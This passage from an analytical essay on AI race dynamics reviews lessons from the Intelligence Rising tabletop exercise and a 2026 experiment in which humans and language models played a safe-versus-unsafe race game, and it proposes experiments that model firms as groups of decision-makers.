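Some evidence from before 2026 comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert asked the three lead facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

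Companies usually raced, and often told governments that safety was important while giving it low priority internally. American companies tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China, so the states often raced through their companies. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, through nationalisation in China or a partnership with companies in the United States. Even when the players agreed to slow down, deception was common.

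Several of these patterns resemble the events of 2026. Government policy in the games was usually slow and reactive, and the White House signed its accord only after a series of security failures. The report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings also fits the patterns in the games. But in 2026, American lab leaders and employees asked for help to slow down, and the White House declined to limit their speed. This would have surprised an analyst who expected pressure for cooperation to come mainly from governments.

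The games include both companies and governments, but they were not designed to test whether both levels are necessary. A better test would run the same scenario with companies in half of the games and only governments in the other half. If governments raced and cooperated equally often in both halves, the companies would not be needed to predict how often governments do either. The lessons also rely on the facilitators' judgement, and the participants' acting may affect the outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that American elections disrupt long-term strategy.

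Laboratory experiments provide more control but fewer players. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), companies choose between safe and unsafe steps without knowing when the race will end. The company ahead at the end wins a prize worth 100, but loses everything if its unsafe steps lead to a setback. If the winner took only unsafe steps, the chance of a setback is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. A company that finishes behind keeps its earnings from each round, however many unsafe steps it took.

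The paper compares several strategies in an evolutionary model, which predicts more caution as the danger grows. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, it is to start safe and then copy the rival.

People in the earlier two-player experiment did not clearly follow this pattern. The planned comparison found no clear difference in behaviour between the two higher-risk versions. In exploratory analysis, people's unsafe choices were related to how they had started, the rival's last move and their position in the race. The lack of a clear difference is a reason for caution about race models in which greater danger reliably makes players more careful, though it doesn't prove that danger has no effect.

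*Humans Are More Diverse* also tests seven AI language models in races with two to five companies. The models differed greatly in how they responded to rivals and to their own position in the race, and adding companies had no consistent effect. Some could state the rules correctly but got the score or their payoffs wrong. Giving them the correct arithmetic or relabelling the options sometimes changed their choices, even though the game was the same. Their choices are therefore not a reliable guide to how a real lab would behave.

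Some of the prompts described a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, or as believing that rivals could gain from mutual restraint. These prompts come closest to modelling the inside of a firm, but they only change the personality of a single decision-maker. Each player still represents a whole company, with no staff who can object, no board that can overrule the executive and no government that can impose a fine.

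Researchers could test how much levels matter with an experiment in which three people run each company and vote on every step. They would pay one person for progress, one for final profit and one for avoiding a setback. Before the race, the researchers would use Csaszar and Eklund's method to calculate payoffs that should lead a single player to make the same choices as the group. Other people would then play alone with those payoffs. If the groups and the individuals raced equally often, treating a company as one player would have passed a demanding test. The researchers could then add a regulator who can impose fines and must win an election, and check whether the same payoffs still predicted the companies' choices.
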